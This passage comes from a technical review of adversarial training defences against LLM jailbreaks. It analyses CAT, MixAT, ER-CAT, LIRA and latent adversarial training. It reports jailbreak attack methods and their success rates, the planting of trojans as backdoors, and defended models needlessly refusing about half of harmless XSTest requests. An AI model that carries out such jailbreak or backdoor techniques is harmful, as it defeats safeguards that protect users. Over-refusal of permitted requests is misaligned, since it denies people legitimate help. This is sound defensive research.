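Most of the improvement seems to come from training on both kinds of attack. On Zephyr, the failure rate fell from 67.5% with CAT to 22.5% with DualAT. MixAT, which also perturbs the rewritten requests themselves, lowered it by another 7.5 points, or three requests out of 40. On Llama 3, MixAT failed on five fewer requests than DualAT. These differences are small for such a short test, but on both models MixAT failed less often than DualAT and answered more harmless requests.

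Dékány and colleagues claim that MixAT best balances robustness and usefulness, but it refused more than half of the XSTest requests on three of the four models. CAT refused about half of them on Zephyr, although Xhonneux and colleagues had found almost no refusals on their own, much simpler set of requests. The two groups also report different results for PAIR, which succeeded on 10% of requests in the original test of CAT on Zephyr but on 42.5% when Dékány and colleagues tested the published model. Different attack settings could explain the gap, but it is a reason for caution about low success rates measured only by a defence's developers.

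MixAT was least effective against GCG, which succeeded on 22.5% of requests to Llama 3. Adding a small share of GCG examples to the training data reduced this to 2.5%, but raised the estimated cost of training from about $8 to $64. MixAT also works better when the attacks are generated against the current model throughout training. When Dékány and colleagues generated them all in advance, using the original model, the overall failure rate on Llama 3 rose from 25% to 52.5%. Ivgi and Berant had found the same advantage when defending BERT against word substitution.

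On Zephyr, MixAT took four hours to train and CAT took six hours and 40 minutes on the same two processors. MixAT finished sooner because it made only 300 updates, compared with 760 for CAT. Each update took longer with MixAT, about 48 seconds compared with 32 seconds for CAT.

### Regularising the embedding table

A more recent variant changes the loss instead of the attack. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, added a penalty on the embedding table to CAT:

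$$L_{\text{CAT}}+\beta\sum_{i=1}^{d}(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$$

The singular values σᵢ measure how strongly the table stretches different directions, and σ̄ is their average. The penalty increases when the table stretches some directions much more than others. A theoretical analysis of a simplified model had suggested that more even stretching would improve robustness. Unlike Xhonneux and colleagues, Fu and Wang trained the embedding layer, so the embeddings could in principle grow until perturbations within the radius were relatively small. The penalty may limit this growth, but it would not stop all the singular values from growing together if they were equal.

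They tested the method, ER-CAT, on six models and concluded that it balances robustness and usefulness better than CAT. On Vicuna, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, the win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 36.7% with CAT to 65.1%, while the success rate of GCG, a jailbreak attack, rose only from 12.6% to 16.4%. But on Llama 3.1 the win rate fell from 45.7% to 29.7%, with no consistent gain in robustness.

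ER-CAT also differed from CAT in both the penalty and the weight on the adversarial part of the loss, which Fu and Wang set to 0.5 for CAT and 0.1 for ER-CAT. A lower weight alone could make a model more useful and slightly easier to attack, as happened on Vicuna. They did not report CAT with a weight of 0.1, and changing β between 0.2 and 1.0 had no clear effect on the two models they tested, so the results do not establish that the penalty caused the improvement.

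## Whether the old effects reappear in chat models

BERT-era researchers reported that training on perturbed embeddings raised accuracy on ordinary test data and gave some protection against word substitutions, even though the training included none. The protection has reappeared in chat models, but ordinary performance has usually got worse.

### Why ordinary performance might not improve

FreeLB and SMART perturbed the examples the model was learning to classify, and the test data came from the same sources. Any added stability therefore applied to the kind of text researchers tested the model on. CAT perturbs only harmful requests, which make up an eighth of its training examples. It trains on harmless conversations without perturbing them, so nothing in its loss makes the model more stable on ordinary questions.

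The training target is also different. A sentiment classifier that resists a perturbation still has to tell positive reviews from negative ones, but a chat model only has to produce the same refusal for every harmful request. If it learns too broad a category of harmful requests, it will refuse harmless questions too. The loss on harmless conversations counteracts this, but mainly for questions like those in the training data.

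These reasons do not apply to every use of perturbed embeddings in a chat model. In NEFTune, Jain and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings of ordinary instructions, and win rates rose, although longer answers explained part of the gain.

### The same method on a classifier and a chat model

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested both kinds of model. Their method perturbs a hidden layer instead of the embeddings:

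$$\min_\theta\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\;L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here f is the part of the network below the chosen layer and g is the part above it. If f is only the embedding lookup, this is the BERT-era objective, which they used as a baseline. They expected hidden layers to work better because these represent concepts more compactly, so adversarial perturbations there might trigger failures that no known input triggers. As a control, they trained with random perturbations of the hidden layer.

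In each experiment, the researchers first planted trojans in a model, which are hidden faults that make it misbehave on particular inputs. They then trained the model further on clean data with each of the three methods, at several radii, and plotted clean performance against robustness.

The text classification experiment used DeBERTa-v3-large to detect descriptions of people being injured. The training data included 250 copies of each of eight mislabelled examples, which planted eight trojans in the model. The tests covered ordinary held-out text, the trojans, and a fixed set of misleading texts that people had written for an earlier study. Perturbing the third of the model's 24 layers improved the area under the trade-off curve between clean and robust performance by 1.1% more than perturbing embeddings on the misleading texts, and by 1.0% more on the trojans. Hidden-layer training did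 better where clean and robust performance were most evenly balanced, but not everywhere.

This experiment is the closest to the BERT-era work, but it does not establish whether perturbing embeddings still raises clean accuracy. Casper and colleagues compared the three methods with one another, not with the same extra training without perturbations. The better clean performance they report is relative to embedding training.

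The text-generation experiment used Llama-2-7b-chat and two datasets, each with desirable and undesirable text. The first stage trained the model on 10,000 examples of each kind and planted eight trojans, each a keyword that triggers a nonsense reply. The second stage trained it on 10,000 desirable examples with perturbations that raised the loss on that text. This is much closer to FreeLB than to CAT, because the perturbations apply to good responses and do not aim at a chosen harmful one.

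The results depended on the dataset. On BeaverTails, hidden-layer training was better than embedding training at making undesirable text less likely while keeping desirable text likely. On Anthropic's dataset of preferred and rejected replies, the losses on both kinds of reply rose and fell together under every method, probably because the replies were very similar. Hidden-layer training was better at removing trojans on Anthropic's dataset, while embedding training was better on BeaverTails. With some settings, all three methods made a trojan more entrenched, even though the training data did not contain its trigger.

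These measurements are all losses on held-out text. Casper and colleagues did not test how useful the model's answers were or how well it resisted jailbreaks, so the experiment provides little evidence about either old effect. Later work, described in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), aimed hidden-layer perturbations at particular harmful behaviours, which brings the method closer to CAT.

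### Lost usefulness and needless refusals

Fu and Wang measured usefulness more directly. They trained six chat models with CAT and with ER-CAT, their variant that penalises uneven singular values in the embedding matrix. They used Llama 3 70B to compare each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, and corrected the scores for answer length. The table gives win rates in percent. The stricter version of CAT uses the loss cut-offs that Xhonneux and colleagues chose.

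| Model | Original | CAT | CAT, original cut-offs | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 76.9 | 36.7 | 23.6 | 65.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 91.0 | 15.8 | 12.1 | 29.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.7 | 67.5 | 67.7 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.0 | 45.7 | 52.5 | 29.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 91.1 | 77.1 | 71.1 | 74.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 64.0 | 41.8 | 38.9 | 40.4 |

CAT lowered every model's win rate by 14 to 75 points. Training took only 60 updates, each on 8 harmful requests and 56 harmless conversations, so 480 perturbed requests (counting repeats) were enough to reduce Mistral's win rate from 91% to 16%.

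Some of the loss may come from the harmless conversations, since training a well-tuned model on a general dialogue dataset can make its answers worse. Fu and Wang retrained Vicuna with perturbation radii from 0 to 0.1, which partly tests this explanation. CAT's win rate fell rapidly as the radius grew, so on that model the perturbations themselves seem to reduce usefulness.

The win rate also depends on the cut-offs at which training eases off. Fu and Wang lowered the cut-off for the refusal from a probability of 0.61 to 0.37 and raised the one for the harmful response from 0.007 to 0.05, so that training eases off earlier. This raised the win rate on four models, barely changed it on Llama 2 and lowered it by 7 points on Llama 3.1.

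Models trained with CAT also scored lower on MT-Bench and refused about half of the harmless requests in XSTest. Fu and Wang did not count refusals, so it is unclear how much of the fall in win rates comes from refusals and how much from poorer answers.

Other kinds of defence have done less damage. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) describes LIRA, which trains a model to represent a malicious instruction internally the same way as a similar one it already handles safely. A stronger version, AdLIRA, alternates between training the early layers to get around this defence and training the middle layers to restore it. Gemma 2 9B refused 0.8% of harmless requests after LIRA training and none after AdLIRA training. Its scores on a set of multiple-choice exam questions changed by less than one point.

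LIRA may preserve usefulness better because it penalises any change in the model's probabilities on harmless text, whereas CAT rewards only one reference reply. But the harmless requests came from a dataset from which Easley and Farquhar had removed doubtful cases, so they were probably easier than those in XSTest. With AdLIRA, the smaller Gemma 2 2B refused 3.1% of harmless requests and its exam score fell by 5.9 points.

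### Attacks made of real text

The other old effect did reappear. Fu and Wang attacked the same six models with 100 harmful requests, using six methods that produce real text. GCG, BEAST, GCQ and Zhu's AutoDAN (not the AutoDAN used in the original tests of CAT) search for a 20-piece suffix to the request. The other two methods are PAIR and DeepInception. DeepInception places the request in a role-play scenario written by people. The table shows each method's success rate in percent, averaged over the six models.

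| Attack | Original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 54.1 | 14.3 | 12.5 |
| BEAST | 49.2 | 12.2 | 11.3 |
| GCQ | 37.8 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| Zhu's AutoDAN | 15.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| DeepInception | 38.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| PAIR | 42.3 | 9.7 | 9.6 |

CAT lowered the success rate in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and attack. The exception was GCQ on Llama 2, where the rate rose from 5.6% to 8.0%.

These rates are averages over five answers to each prompt, but a real attacker can keep asking until one answer is harmful. If at least one harmful answer in five counts as a success, GCG's success rate against CAT rises from 12.6% to 31% on Vicuna and from 18% to 40% on Gemma.

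A model that answers everything badly is also hard to jailbreak, so some of this protection may reflect lost ability. GCG succeeded on only 7.4% of requests to Mistral after CAT, but that model had also lost most of its usefulness. Qwen 2.5 is better evidence because its win rate fell only from 91.1% to 77.1%, while GCG's success rate fell from 71.2% to 20.6%.

### A linear model of the training

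Fu and Wang also tried to explain why small shifts in embeddings would protect a model against a suffix made of real words. They studied a transformer simple enough to solve with algebra, using a task from research on in-context learning, a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters.

Each prompt contains N examples, (x₁, y₁) to (x_N, y_N), followed by a query x_q. Every answer follows the rule y = w·x, where *w* is a hidden vector that differs for each prompt. If the examples are (1, 2), (2, 4) and (−1, −2) and the query is 3, the right answer is 6.

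The model is a single attention layer without the usual softmax, so its only nonlinear operations are products between its inputs. It first multiplies every input x by an embedding matrix W. In training, an adversary shifts the embedding of each example by up to ε to increase the squared error on the query. In the test, the adversary shifts the last M inputs, which represent a jailbreak suffix, by up to ρ each before the embedding step. The theory sets no limit on ρ relative to ε, so it also covers attacks that land outside the training radius, as a replacement word can.

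The analysis relies on several assumptions:

- The inputs and the hidden vector *w* come from normal distributions.
- Training starts with most of the attention weights at zero.
- The embeddings have no more dimensions than the inputs.
- Training minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss, because the loss itself has no convenient exact solution.

The trained model then predicts

$$\hat y_q=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,x_i^{\top}W^{\top}\Big(W\Gamma\Lambda W^{\top}+\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)\,\epsilon^2 I\Big)^{-1}W\Lambda x_q$$

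where Λ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, and Γ is nearly equal to Λ when there are many examples.

The formula is easier to read when each input is a single number with variance 1. W is then just a scale, *a*, and with many examples the prediction is approximately

$$\hat y_q\approx\frac{a^2}{a^2+\epsilon^2}\,\hat w\,x_q$$

Here ŵ is the average of x_i y_i, which estimates *w* from the examples. If *a* is 1, a radius of 0 leaves the estimate unchanged, a radius of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.8, and a radius of 1 halves it. Adversarial training thus pulls the model's predictions towards zero and makes it rely less on the examples, so an attacker who corrupts some of them has less influence on the prediction.

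For the general case, Fu and Wang prove an upper bound on the expected error under attack:

$$R\;\le\;O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

The σᵢ are the singular values of W, and σ_min is the smallest of them. A longer suffix or a larger shift increases the bound, while a larger training radius decreases it. Fu and Wang conclude that this "clearly explains" why CAT can defend against text-based jailbreaks.

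### What the bound does not establish

The bound is too loose to support that conclusion. In the proof, the final O(1) term is Tr(Λ), the average squared size of the right answer. A model that ignores the prompt and always predicts zero has an expected error of half that amount, whatever the attacker does. So the bound does not guarantee that the trained model does better than this one, no matter how large the radius is.

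A falling upper bound also does not mean that the error itself falls. In the single-number case, suppose the attacker can change ŵ by up to a fraction *c* of the true *w*, and write *k* for the shrinkage factor a²/(a² + ε²). The worst error, as a fraction of the right answer, is

$$1-k(1-c)$$

With *c* = 0.2, the error is 0.2 without adversarial training but 0.6 with a radius of 1, so adversarial training makes the model worse against this attack. With *c* = 3, the error falls from 3 to 2. Shrinking the prediction helps only if *c* is above 1, meaning that the attacker can reverse the sign of the estimate. Even then, the error is never lower than it would be if the model always predicted zero.

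The treatment of the embedding matrix is another weakness. Fu and Wang train this matrix along with the other parameters, but their proof treats a term that contains it as a constant. In the single-number case with many examples, the lowest loss that the other parameters can reach is about

$$\frac{2\epsilon^2}{a^2+\epsilon^2}$$

The penalty keeps falling as *a* grows, so training would enlarge the embeddings until the fixed radius hardly mattered. Training could reduce the penalty in BERT-era models in the same way. The solution is valid if the embedding matrix stays fixed, but then it does not describe how training changes that matrix.

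The simplified model is also far from a chat model. Its attacker makes continuous changes to numerical inputs and tries to cause any large error, whereas a jailbreak consists of whole words and tries to obtain a particular kind of answer. Fu and Wang defend the comparison by pointing out that a real model also computes its embeddings with a matrix multiplication, and that earlier work found similarities between linear and ordinary attention. These similarities justify studying the simplified model, but they do not make its theorem apply to Llama or Qwen. The theory suggests that training may work by limiting how strongly any part of the prompt can affect the output, but the evidence that CAT protects real models comes from attacks on those models.

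### Testing the theory's prediction about embeddings

The bound is smaller when the singular values are similar, a prediction that researchers can test on real models. With a radius ε of 0.5 and two singular values of 1, the sum of fourth powers divided by (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) is about 1.9. With singular values of 1.9 and 0.1, which have the same average, it is about 208. This is why Fu and Wang added a penalty on the variance of the singular values in ER-CAT.

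As intended, the penalty lowered the embedding table's largest singular value and raised its smallest compared with CAT, while the average changed by less than 2%. Fu and Wang acknowledge that the values may still be too far apart.

The effect on robustness was mixed. Compared with CAT, ER-CAT lowered the attack success rate in 18 of the 36 combinations of model and attack, raised it in 13 and left 5 unchanged. The Llama 2 results fit the prediction best, since all six attacks succeeded less often and the win rate fell by only 1.8 points. On Vicuna, all six attacks succeeded more often. ER-CAT also put less weight on the adversarial loss, so even the Llama 2 results cannot be attributed to the singular values alone.

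### Attacks on the embeddings themselves

Easley and Farquhar tested their defence with two attacks. The first, PEZ, searches for a prefix or suffix of 60 real word pieces. It runs gradient descent on their embeddings but replaces each embedding with that of the nearest real piece before every pass through the model. The attacker gets ten tries per request. The second attack skips the replacement step and optimises the embeddings of the request directly, so its result may not correspond to any text.

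Easley and Farquhar found that, without a further restriction, embedding attacks "essentially always succeed against all methods", including their own. They therefore set every gradient entry smaller than a threshold to zero, which prevents the attacker from making very fine adjustments. The table gives success rates in percent on Gemma 2 9B with this restriction. Gradient difference training makes harmful answers less likely and harmless ones more likely. Circuit breakers change the model's internal representations of harmful requests so that they no longer resemble the originals.

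| Training | Restricted embedding attack | PEZ (real text) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.3 | 57.1 |
| Gradient difference | 93.9 | 44.5 |
| Circuit breakers | 93.7 | 22.2 |
| LIRA | 75.0 | 19.0 |
| AdLIRA | 49.2 | 1.5 |

A model that resisted every embedding attack would also resist every text attack, but the reverse does not follow. Circuit breakers barely reduced the success rate of the embedding attack but cut the success rate of PEZ, a text attack, by more than half. An embedding attack that always succeeds therefore shows very little about how well a defence works against people who can only enter text. It does show that the model can still produce harmful answers, which matters when anyone can download the weights.

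The finding also does not apply directly to CAT, because Easley and Farquhar did not test any model trained on perturbed embeddings. They reported that successful unrestricted attacks hardly changed the length or direction of the embeddings. At a cosine similarity of 0.999, for example, the perturbation would be about 4.5% as long as the original embedding, close to the 5% relative radius that CAT used on several models. CAT might stop many attacks of that size, but Xhonneux and colleagues found that an attacker with no limit on the radius could still defeat it.

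AdLIRA's low rates also call for some caution. The threshold applies to the gradient, so a defence that only made gradients smaller would also appear to resist the restricted attack. PEZ relies on gradients too, but without the threshold. Easley and Farquhar excluded paraphrasing attacks from their evaluation, so the 1.5% does not measure how AdLIRA would handle requests reworded by a person or another chat model.
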